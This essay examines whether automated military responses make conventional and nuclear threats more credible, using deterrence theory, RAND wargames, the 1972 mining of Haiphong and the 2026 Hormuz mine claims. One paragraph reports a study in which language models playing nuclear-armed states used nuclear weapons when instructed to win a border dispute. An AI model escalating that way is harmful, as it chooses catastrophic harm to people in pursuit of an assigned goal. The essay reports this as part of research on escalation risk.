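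Automation is useful against small incursions mainly when the defender has no proportionate response to offer. Suppose that a state is tempted to seize a border post worth 2 points to it, and that the defender threatens a major attack that would do 20 points of harm. The threat works only if the intruder thinks the chance of attack is above 10 percent. The intruder may well put it lower, because, as Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966), "Many territories are just not worth a war". A machine could make the attack seem likely enough to deter the intruder, but a smaller threat could also work. If the defender promised a limited counterattack that would do 3 points of harm, and the intruder thought there was a 90 percent chance of it, the expected harm would be 2.7 points and the intruder would stay away. The weakness of massive retaliation was that it offered no such limited response.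 Using a machine to fix that weakness would mean accepting a large war over a border post whenever the threat failed. An intruder who knew the trigger might also stop just short of it.

A machine ought to add almost nothing to a threat against a much weaker state, because the attacker has little to lose. If the target already puts the chance of attack at 95 percent, perfect automation widens the range of stakes over which it yields by 1 point. Sechser argues in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that adversaries can still doubt American threats because the United States may lose little by using limited force, but would lose much more in the long ground operations needed to defeat a stubborn opponent. In 2011, for example, President Obama ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, and Muammar Qaddafi knew that the United States was unwilling to occupy the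 country, so he could expect air strikes and still doubt that anything worse would follow. A machine can launch missiles on a trigger, but it cannot commit a government to the years of occupation that weak states have reason to doubt.

### Do nuclear threats have a special credibility problem?

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) argue in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, that nuclear weapons are poor tools of compellence. Conventional forces can do most of the same military jobs, and nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing territory or rescuing hostages because they may destroy the thing in dispute. Using them would also have severe political and economic consequences, including sanctions, isolation and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. A state demanding a change in the status quo rarely has enough at stake to justify those consequences.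 Brinkmanship could in principle make such threats more believable, but leaders prefer to keep control.

Some of these consequences come from what scholars call the nuclear taboo, a widely shared expectation that states will not use nuclear weapons and will suffer terribly if they do. The taboo helps explain why a nuclear threat can be hard to believe even when the target has no nuclear weapons. No comparable taboo covers conventional missile strikes. In an earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann write that compellent threats are more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the disputed item and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Conventional weapons can often meet both conditions. On this reasoning, automation should usually add less credibility to a conventional threat than to a nuclear one, because there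 is less doubt to remove.

Not everyone accepts that nuclear threats are so weak. A reply to Sechser and Fuhrmann on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that nuclear strategists have started from the credibility problem since 1960 and have been looking for ways around it ever since. Automation is another proposed way around it, so the reply strengthens the case that automation helps only threats that have this problem to begin with.

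Sechser and Fuhrmann test their argument on 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, involving 242 challenger-target pairs. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and other challengers 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. After adjusting for the balance of conventional power, the stakes and other factors, they estimate success rates of 29 percent with nuclear weapons and 41 percent without, but the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

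These figures are weak evidence that nuclear threats are less believable than conventional ones, because they compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, and the leaders in these crises rarely mentioned a nuclear attack. Some of the failures were in practice conventional threats by strong states. Several were South African demands in the 1980s that neighbouring countries stop supporting the African National Congress, and others were American demands that Iraq leave Kuwait and that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo.

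In *Roundtable XI-15* (2020), by Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, the book's reviewers raise related doubts. Kyle Beardsley notes that ambitious states, or those that have struggled to coerce others, may be more likely to build nuclear weapons, which would distort any comparison with states without them. Reiter, another reviewer, observes that there have been very few overt nuclear threats to learn from, and Robert Trager puts the number at 19. Nina Tannenwald thinks the book's explanation rests mainly on the severe consequences for a state of using nuclear weapons, including damage to its legitimacy. If she is right, the obstacle is the harm a state would suffer by carrying out its threat, and a conventional attack that would bring the attacker similar harm would face a similar obstacle.

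In their response to Trager and colleagues, Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge that some nuclear threats would be easy to believe. They imagine thousands of Indian troops breaking through Pakistan's defences and marching on Islamabad. India would have to take a Pakistani threat to strike New Delhi seriously, because Pakistan's survival would be at stake and it would have few conventional alternatives. A machine would add little to that threat. It might add a lot to a conventional threat like the one the United States could have made during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, when an attack might have killed the American diplomats it was meant to free. The threat would have been believable because a computer would have attacked despite the risk to the hostages, but no president would have installed it for the same reason.

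### When the target believes the threat and still refuses

Strong states often fail with conventional threats too, prevailing only about a third of the time according to Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Automation would be a promising remedy if targets resisted simply because they thought the threats were bluffs, but much of the research on these failures points to other causes.

Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a target may refuse a demand to protect its reputation. Giving in to a powerful challenger can invite further demands, and the challenger cannot credibly promise to stop. A challenger that understands this can ask for less or offer something in return. But in Sechser's model, military strength makes a challenger more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, and so to offer too little.

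Sechser's example in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. To protect Leningrad from a German attack, Stalin demanded a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus and islands in the Gulf of Finland. His negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would concede, at one point asking repeatedly whether it would give up a particular island. Finland refused the terms, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded. Sechser's explanation for the refusal does not depend on Finland thinking that Stalin was bluffing.

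The fear of further demands is easy to add to the model. Let F be what the target expects to lose later if it gives way now. It then yields only if

p × D > V + F

In the ordinary conventional threat, the harm is 20, the probability of attack (p) is 0.85, and the demand is worth 12. A target with no fear of the future yields, because the expected harm of 17 is more than 12. If fear of the future (F) adds 9 to the demand, the target refuses, and it would refuse even if an attack were certain, because 20 is less than 21. No machine can change that. Reducing the demand from 12 to 7 would make the target yield without any automation. A machine that attacks on a set trigger binds its owner to punish defiance, but the owner can still make a new demand and set a new trigger the next week.

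Coercion also depends on the target believing that it will be spared if it complies, and automation could even make coercion less effective by weakening that belief. Pauly argues that making a threat more credible can make the promise of restraint less credible. If automation raised the perceived chance of attack by 15 percentage points whether the target defied or complied, the target would have no more reason to comply than before.

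This objection applies much more to compellence than to deterrence. In *Militarized Compellent Threats*, Sechser cites the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that giving in to a compellent threat invites future predation, while giving in to a deterrent one does not. A state that decides not to invade its neighbour loses nothing it already owned. F should therefore be small in deterrence, so the simpler formula is a better guide there and a gain in credibility is less likely to be wasted.

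Automation could also change the size of the demand. Sechser's bargaining model implies that stronger states make larger and riskier demands, so extra power need not make them succeed more often. Extra credibility could have the same effect. If automation persuades a target to yield over stakes of up to 20 instead of 17, the coercer may ask for something worth 20, or misjudge the limit and ask for 22. Schwartz and Horowitz kept Russia's demand the same in both versions of their story, as an experiment must, but a real government with a more believable threat could ask for more.

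## Does fear of accidents work as pressure in a conventional crisis?

A machine can also put pressure on an opponent because it might attack by mistake. Even if nobody expects its owner to order an attack, the opponent may prefer to give way rather than live with that danger. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The coercer raises the risk of a disaster that neither side fully controls, rather than promising one, and keeps doing so until the opponent concedes. It might, for example, sail its warships close to the other side's. This tactic is generally called brinkmanship.

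In an illustration published by History News Network, two captives are bound together at the edge of a cliff. When one gives in, both will go free and the other will get a large prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can start dancing towards the edge, and then he only has to convince the other that he will accept a higher risk of slipping.

A threat can put pressure on an opponent because disaster is certain unless he backs down, or because nobody knows whether disaster will follow. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, describes a naval blockade that could work in either way. The blockading state programs autonomous weapons to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. If the weapons are reliable and the approaching fleet knows it, the blockade is a tripwire. If even the blockading state cannot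 predict what the weapons will do, the blockade deters through brinkmanship, if it deters at all. Sacks thinks that unpredictability might deter some attackers but considers the tripwire more stable. He offers this as a framework and does not test it.

### How likely does the accident have to be?

The rule for deliberate threats also works for accidents: a target yields if p × D > V, where p is now the chance of a mistake. Suppose the demand is worth 10 points to the target, a conventional attack would do 20 points of harm, and an all-out nuclear war would do 1,000. A target that fears an accidental nuclear war should give in if it thinks the chance is above 1 percent. A target that fears only a mistaken conventional attack should hold out until the chance passes 50 percent. If the likely mistake is a stray missile that would do 2 points of harm, the target should hold out even if the mistake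 is certain.

It is easy to imagine a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in a tense crisis, but a 50 percent chance of a mistaken attack would require weapons so unreliable that their owner probably wouldn't deploy them.

Like any threat, the risk of an accident creates pressure only if giving in reduces that risk. Suppose nuclear war counts as 1,000 points of harm, and the chance of an accidental one is 1.5 percent while the target resists and 1 percent after it complies. Complying then saves the target only 5 points of expected harm, too little to justify giving up something worth 10. The rise in perceived accident risk among the British public is therefore little evidence of whether accidents create pressure, because the survey question was about mistakes that Russia might make even if NATO stayed behind the red line.

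### Borrowing danger from nuclear weapons

Between nuclear-armed states, the main danger of a mistaken conventional strike may be that it leads to nuclear war. Suppose a conventional clash does 20 points of harm and a nuclear war does 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that automated forces start a clash by mistake, and a 5 percent chance that such a clash grows into nuclear war. The clash itself then adds 2 points of expected harm, and the possibility of nuclear war adds 5. Most of the pressure comes from nuclear weapons that nobody has threatened to use. If neither side had them, the same forces would create only the 2 points. This route to nuclear war is realistic. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged that the most likely pathways to nuclear escalation in the Indo-Pacific begin with a conventional war.

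The political scientist Robert Powell published a model of brinkmanship in 2015 that links conventional force to the risk of nuclear war. In standard accounts, the balance of military strength plays almost no role because states compete only over who will run more risk. Powell thought this fit poorly with some real crises, in which using more conventional force seemed to improve leaders' chances in the fighting but also raise the risk of nuclear war. One of the model's main results is that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

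A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A challenger wants something worth 20 points. Its chance of winning it is 40 percent with a small force, 60 percent with a medium one and 80 percent with a large one. It would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war grows with the size of the force, and grows faster if the defender is likely to hold out.

| Force used | Expected gain | Nuclear risk, and net result, if the defender is probably less resolute | Nuclear risk, and net result, if the defender is probably more resolute |
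|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 8 | 0.1%, leaving 7 | 0.3%, leaving 5 |
| **Medium** | 12 | 0.2%, leaving 10 | 0.9%, leaving 3 |
| **Large** | 16 | 0.4%, leaving 12 | 2.0%, leaving −4 |

The challenger should use the large force against the less resolute defender and the small force against the more resolute one.

Now suppose that automation makes the challenger's forces more erratic and triples every risk. Against the less resolute defender, the net results become 5, 6 and 4, so the challenger should switch from the large force to the medium one. But the defender faces the extra risk too. If the disputed thing is worth 5 points to the defender and it considers only the risk of nuclear war, it would have resisted even the large ordinary force, because its expected loss was 4. It gives in to the medium automated force because its expected loss is now 6. Automation can therefore lead a challenger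 to use less force and still gain more.

*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a more recent model that also treats conventional forces as affecting both the balance of power and the risk of nuclear war. It covers disputes over things that both states may be willing to fight for conventionally, but that neither values enough to launch a deliberate nuclear strike. The risk that conventional fighting will lead to nuclear war should matter most in these disputes, because a direct nuclear threat would be hard to believe.

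*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional force can coerce nuclear powers without relying on fear of escalation. According to the paper, the challenger needs a strong nuclear retaliatory capability and a conventional option that can succeed militarily without crossing certain escalation thresholds. On this view, success depends on restraint, so an erratic machine would be a handicap because it might cross a threshold that its owner meant to respect. A reliable machine could help if it kept to limits that a frightened crew might ignore.

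### When machines react to machines

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how two sides' autonomous weapons could start a fight by accident while working as programmed. In their scenario, two states in a severe crisis deploy swarms of these weapons close to each other. A swarm that waits may not survive an attack, so its software has to react within a split second. It might mistake glinting sunlight for a rocket flame, or a sudden manoeuvre for the start of an attack. One swarm's reaction could then set off the other's, in an exchange that neither government can rehearse in advance, and the fighting could spread before anyone can step in.

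Altmann and Sauer take their examples of runaway algorithms from markets. In 2011, the pricing software of two Amazon sellers, responding to each other, pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a collapse of American share prices, until circuit breakers suspended trading. These cases show that interacting algorithms can produce results nobody intended, but not how often algorithms that control weapons would do so. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority above two hostile states can step in to stop their algorithms. Armed forces, however, have far more reason than booksellers to build limits into their own software. Both authors belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and they conclude that states should ban such weapons.

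Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that this mechanism does not operate if the opponent has no autonomous weapons, so it would be of little use to a strong state that wants to frighten a weak one. Its speed is another drawback, because a fight that begins in a fraction of a second leaves no time to concede. Any pressure has to work beforehand, while the swarms face each other, and only on leaders who understand what might happen.

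### What happened in RAND's wargame

RAND's wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* simulated a crisis of this kind. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong names the countries but not the people who played them, so it is hard to judge how closely the players' choices resemble those of real commanders.

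The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published a move-by-move account in December 2020. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions, but the carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much. China then watched without intervening as American and Japanese warships held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with the ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous operation.

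Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and ship-based drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus, which suffered some damage and casualties. The allies pulled back beyond missile range, and China declared victory. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

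RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The Sasakawa account puts more emphasis on misunderstanding and on the seemingly minor consequences of attacking something with nobody aboard. China may have seen little risk in attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft, but those attacks brought its opponents into a fight that then killed people. The account also reports RAND's view that escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and humans are on the battlefield. China was roughly in that position, while the allies relied more on human decisions and uncrewed equipment.

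The game is better evidence that automation can make a crisis get out of hand than that fear of this wins concessions. The allied fleets withdrew after missiles hit them, not because they were worried about a mistake. The clearest attempt to use automation as a signal, the autonomous missile defences, produced no visible reaction. (They may have been a poor test, since missile defences threaten only someone who fires missiles.)

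A single game also can't show that the machines caused the escalation, because no matching group played with ordinary ships and aircraft. An essay on War on the Rocks argues that games played only once or twice are valuable partly for showing how players reach their decisions. RAND's game is useful in that way because it suggests how a crisis could go wrong, though it gives no estimate of how often one would.

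A newer set of games suggests that a side's goals are another possible cause of escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), language models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war in the original version, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. Because they ran each version only a few times, League and Dawson say they cannot tell what caused the change. But China in RAND's game also set out to impose its will, and it might have escalated with crewed forces too.

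League and Dawson varied the players' weapons and goals, not how far the conventional forces were automated. After running Aquatic Tiger, a 2026 game about Taiwan, the Atlantic Council judged long-range autonomous underwater vehicles helpful but not decisive. That finding doesn't show whether China would fear a mistake by one of them more than a mistake by a crewed submarine. The crisis games in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, come closer to the right design because they randomly varied what experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's use of AI. The same method could vary whether the rival's ships and aircraft were automated.

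### Secure arsenals and faster wars

How much pressure an automated conventional force can draw from the risk of nuclear war depends partly on how secure the other side's nuclear weapons are. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states confident in this capability are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces, because they have less to gain. A state that fears losing its arsenal may accept an unreliable system to gain speed or endurance. Horowitz, who also co-wrote the study of automated nuclear threats, thinks this might make automation more tempting to North Korea or even Pakistan. The same fear could also explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers.

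Conventional uses of AI could weaken that confidence. If they speed up warfare, leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch as soon as they detect an attack, or authorize subordinates in advance to fire. AI could also combine data from drones and undersea sensors to track mobile missile launchers and submarines, making them easier targets for precise conventional weapons.

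Horowitz gives reasons to doubt each of these dangers. A launcher can move between detection and attack, and underwater vehicles have limited power and trouble communicating. Nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war quickly, so an even faster defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence. (A purely conventional war could still endanger nuclear forces if both depend on the same command systems.) He also expects the risk to be greatest early on, when people trust the technology too much, and to fall as they gain experience. Horowitz says the evidence does not yet support even a weak empirical claim about how algorithms will affect nuclear stability, so his argument about second-strike confidence is a prediction.

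If he is right, the states most susceptible to this pressure are also the most dangerous to pressure. Fast, automated conventional forces should worry a state with a small, vulnerable arsenal more than one with a secure arsenal. But the vulnerable state is also more likely to respond by loosening control over its nuclear weapons. The coercer then faces more danger than it meant to create, and withdrawing its forces may not remove that danger.

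### The coercer is on the cliff too

In brinkmanship, each side should tolerate a risk of war no greater than its stake divided by the harm it would suffer in that war. If nuclear war would do each side 1,000 points of harm, a target with a stake of 10 points should tolerate a risk of up to 1 percent, and a coercer with a stake of 15 up to 1.5 percent. A risk of 1.2 percent would make the target give way. If the coercer's stake were only 8, it would have to stop at 0.8 percent, and a target that knew this could wait. Automation can raise the risk, but it does not raise the coercer's stake in the dispute, so it cannot by itself determine which side gives way first.

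Fear of escalation may also keep autonomous weapons out of a crisis. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the United States unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because senior officials would worry about escalation and about AI models whose workings they cannot inspect. When a mistaken conventional strike carries no nuclear danger, the coercer can accept the risk more easily because the strike would hurt the target first, but the risk also puts much less pressure on the target.

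Brinkmanship also assumes that leaders can lose control of events. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has objected that the theory of inadvertent war rests largely on one interpretation of the July Crisis of 1914, according to a roundtable in RJISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security. If leaders usually regain control after an accident, the nuclear danger from a mistaken clash is lower than the 5 percent assumed earlier, and a target has less reason to give in to avoid a clash.

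Targets could learn the same lesson from experience. Suppose a target thinks the chance that a conventional error escalates is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent, which averages to 5.5 percent. After 20 errors without escalation, it should see only about a 13 percent chance that the higher figure is right, and its average estimate should fall to about 2.2 percent. Nobody seems to have tested whether governments learn this way.

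Frequent errors also show that the weapons are unreliable. If the target discovers that errors are three times as common as it had thought, the danger over a whole crisis rises slightly, even though each error now seems less alarming. Some errors may also look deliberate, since, as Horowitz notes, it is hard to signal that an incident involving software was an accident. A coercer could exploit this difficulty by passing off a deliberate strike as a malfunction, and a target that suspects this has good reason not to treat the next malfunction as harmless.

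## Would an opponent believe that a conventional response had been automated?

An automated threat puts pressure on an opponent only if the opponent believes the response has been automated. In the nuclear scenarios, intelligence agencies confirmed that it had been. In their 2025 preprint, *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about the automation could weaken a threat, and they leave the size of this effect to later research.

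### Four claims that are hard to prove

A real target has to believe that the system exists, that it is active, that it will recognise the trigger and that nobody will override it. Small doubts about each claim add up. If the target is 80 percent confident of each one, given the ones before it, it should put the chance of an automated attack at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. There is also a 49 percent chance that the system doesn't exist, is off or misses the trigger. A human leader might still order the attack in those cases, and if that happened 30 percent of the time, it would add about 15 percentage points to the chance of an attack.

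The total is about 56 percent. For the conventional threat that would also hurt the side carrying it out, with a harm of 20 to the target, the target would yield over stakes of up to 11 points. That limit would be 6 if there were no machine and 20 if the target had complete faith in a perfect one. Almost two-thirds of the possible gain from automation is lost, even though the target thinks each of the four claims is likely.

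Satellites can photograph a missile launcher but may not show whether it is automated, because autonomy is mostly software. In a 2019 article on lethal autonomous weapons, Horowitz notes that it is uncertain what military AI can do at all and that its programming is opaque. An operator may also be able to switch a weapon between manual and automatic without changing how it looks, so proof that the automatic mode was on yesterday is weak evidence that it is on today.

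The owner would have to reveal how the machine works to prove that it will recognise the trigger. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the source code of an automated nuclear system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The same is true of a conventional system, because an intruder who knew what the sensors detect would know what to hide from them.

The hardest claim to prove may be that an automated response has no override. A government can't show that there isn't a hidden off switch, and it has good reason to keep one in case of a malfunction.

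If opponents give way to automated threats, a state has a reason to bluff, because it can announce an automated response without the danger of building one. Suppose that out of ten states, one automates its response and announces it, and three others falsely announce the same. Only one of the four announcements is true, so a sensible target will discount them all.

Schwartz and Horowitz list several things that could make a claim of automation more believable. A leader who announces an automated system stakes his reputation on it, and spies or intercepted messages may confirm or expose the claim. A target may also believe that an autocrat who distrusts his own army, or a leader who is losing a war and needs to gamble, would automate a response. Schwartz and Horowitz add that even a reasonable chance that the system is real may be enough to make a target consider backing down.

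That last argument is much stronger for nuclear threats. If a machine that the target only half believes in raises the perceived chance of attack by 5 percentage points, it adds 50 points of expected harm when the attack would do 1,000 points of damage, but only 1 point when it would do 20. The target therefore needs to be more fully convinced that a conventional response is automated.

### Testing a conventional system

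It also has a better chance of doing so, because some conventional weapons already fire without a further human decision. Horowitz (2016) gives the example of close-in weapon systems, such as the rapid-fire guns that protect warships from missiles, and describes their autonomy as human-supervised, meaning that a person can step in. An owner can demonstrate such a gun to foreign officers on a test range. This proves that the gun exists and can hit a target by itself, but not that the one on the border is in automatic mode.

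The neighbour can test whether the gun is automatic by sending a cheap drone across the line. Suppose it initially thinks there is an even chance that the gun is automatic. An automatic gun would fire at the drone 90 percent of the time, and a gun under human control 40 percent of the time. The neighbour should then raise its estimate to about 69 percent if the gun fires and lower it to about 14 percent if it does not.

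To test the computer in the Estonian scenario the same way, an opponent would have to deploy strike aircraft and wait to see whether a nuclear war followed. Nobody would do that, so a bluff about nuclear automation could last for years. A conventional bluff is easier to expose, which should discourage bluffing and make claims of conventional automation more believable.

But probing also helps an intruder find ways around a real system. The intruder can learn what triggers the system, jam its sensors or use decoys to exhaust its ammunition. It can also advance in small steps, such as sending ten soldiers at a time if the system fires on groups of 50 or more.

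The owner can make the trigger more sensitive, but then the machine will attack more people by mistake. Perimeter was designed to detect nuclear explosions, which don't happen on an ordinary day, but shepherds, smugglers and fishing boats cross borders all the time. If there are 1,000 harmless crossings a year and the machine misidentifies 1 percent of them as invasions, it will start ten unnecessary fights a year. Because the problem comes from the trigger rather than the punishment, it would also affect a nuclear threat like the one in the experiments, where NATO's conventional missiles and aircraft set off the computer.

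An owner can avoid much of this problem by closing an area to everyone and attacking whatever enters it. Naval mines work this way.

### The mining of Haiphong

On 8 May 1972, during a North Vietnamese offensive in South Vietnam, President Nixon announced on television that the United States was mining the entrances to North Vietnam's ports. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he said that foreign ships would have "three daylight periods to leave in safety". After that, the mines would become active and ships would enter or leave at their own risk.

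Nine aircraft from the carrier Coral Sea laid 36 mines outside Haiphong, the port that received all of North Vietnam's fuel and most of its imported military supplies. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 070* records that the Navy timed the drop to the minute to coincide with the speech and set the mines to activate after 72 hours. Only one British and four Soviet ships left in that time.

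The minefield satisfied the four conditions unusually well. The president had announced it and said when it would become active. The trigger was simple, and nobody in Washington had to decide whether to sink a particular ship. A captain couldn't see whether the mines were working, but he could find out only by risking his ship.

Once the mines were laid, the ships' captains decided whether anyone got hurt. *Mines Activate; 31 Ships Trapped* (Pacific Stars and Stripes, 1972) quoted Defense Secretary Melvin Laird as saying, "The mines are not going to go out and seek the ships". He added that laying them only in North Vietnam's territorial waters minimised the chance of a direct confrontation with Soviet-bloc ships on the high seas.

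Automation should help this kind of conventional threat most. If American warships had enforced the closure, someone might have had to order an attack on a Soviet freighter less than two weeks before Nixon was to meet the Soviet leaders at a summit. Moscow could reasonably have doubted that Nixon would allow it. With mines, no one had to give that order, although Nixon had already made the larger decision when he ordered the Navy to lay them.

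The threat to shipping worked almost perfectly. In August 1972, the CIA's *The Overall Impact of the US Bombing and Mining Program* found that no foreign ship had crossed the minefields since they became active, despite contrary press reports and claims by North Vietnam, which had an interest in making the mines look harmless. Twenty-three ships carrying more than 155,000 tons of cargo changed course on their way to North Vietnam. The 26 foreign ships still in Haiphong stayed there and slowly unloaded.

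We cannot know how much of this success came from automation. Captains might also have obeyed a line of destroyers, and merchant captains have little reason to risk a ship for one cargo.

### What North Vietnam conceded

The mines deterred ships' captains with the threat of punishment, but the captains were only a means of reaching the government in Hanoi. Against Hanoi, the mines were part of an attempt at compellence by denial, since Nixon said he wanted to deny it the supplies it needed to continue its offensive.

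North Vietnam adapted by bringing in more goods overland. About 90 percent of its imports had come by sea, and in 1971 its total imports were about 6,800 tons a day. The CIA estimated, from very limited information, that about 3,000 tons a day were arriving overland in June and July 1972. That was less than half the 1971 total, but more than the 2,700 tons a day that the agency thought North Vietnam needed to run its economy and continue the war.

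The minefield worked as the United States had said it would, but North Vietnam found other supply routes. Supplies came from China by rail and truck, and engineers were building fuel pipelines from the border. Chinese freighters also unloaded about 20,000 tons into small boats off the southern coast. Soviet tankers delivered oil to Shanghai, which the CIA took as a sign that China was sending its own oil to North Vietnam in exchange.

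In early July, the CIA's *The Impact of Events Since 8 May 1972 on North Vietnamese Capabilities* (1972) reported no clear sign of a basic shift in Hanoi's policy. It attributed the weakening of North Vietnam's main forces in the South much more to battlefield casualties than to supply shortages. The August memorandum concluded that the mining and accompanying bombing would probably not, by themselves, cause Hanoi unmanageable difficulties through early 1973.

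By August, however, Hanoi was ready to drop one of its key conditions for a peace agreement, according to American RadioWorks. The two sides reached an agreement in October, but South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it. When the United States tried to renegotiate on his behalf, North Vietnam reopened points it had already settled. Nixon then mined Haiphong again in December and ordered a new air campaign, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume IX*. The parties signed a peace agreement in January 1973.

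The Naval History and Heritage Command credits the combination of mining and bombing with bringing North Vietnam to negotiate an end to the war. But Washington had also made concessions. Time's *Nixon at the Brink over Viet Nam* noted that the terms Nixon offered with the mining did not require the Communists to give up territory they had seized in the South. He also promised to withdraw American forces within four months of a ceasefire instead of six. North Vietnam might therefore have eventually agreed because of the mines, the bombs, its losses on the ground or a better offer, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

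### Proving that the threat is over

The mines were better suited to compellence than Schelling's bomb-thrower in one respect, because they continued to do harm without further action once they were in the water, and the United States could offer to remove them. A protocol to the peace agreement required it to do so. Clearance began on 6 February 1973. Washington suspended it in April, saying that Hanoi had failed to meet its own obligations, then resumed it in June and ended it on 18 July.

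Minesweepers and helicopters towing sleds swept Haiphong's main channel for mines, but it also took persuasion to show that the channel was safe. A volunteer crew sailed an old landing ship packed with buffer material through it eight times. An opponent who complies with an automated threat needs this kind of proof that the danger has gone, which is harder to give when nobody can inspect how the machine works. A modern weapon with a remote off switch could end the danger much sooner, but the switch would also weaken the original commitment.

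### Mines and guns on land

The US Navy had used a similar weapon on land with less success. Between 1965 and 1968 its aircraft dropped thousands of Mark 36 Destructors, each containing 500 pounds of explosive, along supply routes in the narrow southern part of North Vietnam. Each was designed to explode when a truck or tank disturbed the magnetic field around it.

These weapons were as automatic as the mines at Haiphong, but the Naval History and Heritage Command says that neither they nor the wider bombing stopped the flow of munitions, though they did force North Vietnam to spend scarce resources on defending its supply line. The results probably differed because the targets had different things at stake, which automation didn't change. North Vietnam was fighting a war and could accept losing some trucks, while a foreign shipowner had much less at stake in the outcome and much more to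 lose in each vessel.

South Korea's sentry guns in the Demilitarized Zone on its border with North Korea are a better-known example on land, but a doubtful case of automation. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that humans operated the guns, which also had an "automatic mode". A North Korean patrol would have trouble telling which mode a gun was in. If the guns deter, it may be because they detect people well at night and can run continuously, whether or not a human decides to fire.

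### Claims about mines in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran's 2026 campaign in the Strait of Hormuz shows how uncertain even a simple automated threat can become. After American and Israeli strikes on 28 February, Iran barred ships linked to either country from the strait, and the United States later blockaded Iranian ports. Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says 2 "violating" tankers hit mines in Hormuz Strait* (2026) reports that in November Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that ships that cooperated with American forces and used an unauthorised route would "definitely" hit mines.

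The US and Iranian governments disagree about whether mines caused the damage. In September the Pentagon said an Iranian missile and drone had hit a tanker that Iran said had struck a mine (Hilotin, *US disputes Iran mine claim*). In October the US military denied further claims and said the main shipping lanes were clear. Naval experts also distrust the Revolutionary Guards' daily announcements, according to Stickings and Watkins (2026) in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*. The claims have continued, and *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines* (gCaptain, 2026) reports one from 4 December.

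If the American account is right, Iran has been presenting deliberate attacks as the work of automatic weapons. That would let it punish a ship while blaming the captain for taking the wrong route, and would make the minefield look more dangerous than it is. Shipowners would find this bluff much harder to expose than an empty one, because Iran would still be carrying out the threat by other means.

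The threat doesn't need to convince everyone. An analyst told Fortune (2026) in March that Iran only had to raise the perceived risk until commercial shippers stayed away. Most major war insurers had withdrawn cover by then, before anyone had established that Iran had laid mines.

The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines* reported on 25 November that Tehran wanted the United States to lift its blockade and end the war on all fronts, and offered to reopen the strait within 48 hours of Washington meeting its conditions. That promise is hard to reconcile with a heavily mined strait, because experts told Toropin and McHugh (2026) in April that clearing the mines could take months. Iran may know where its mines are, or there may be few of them.

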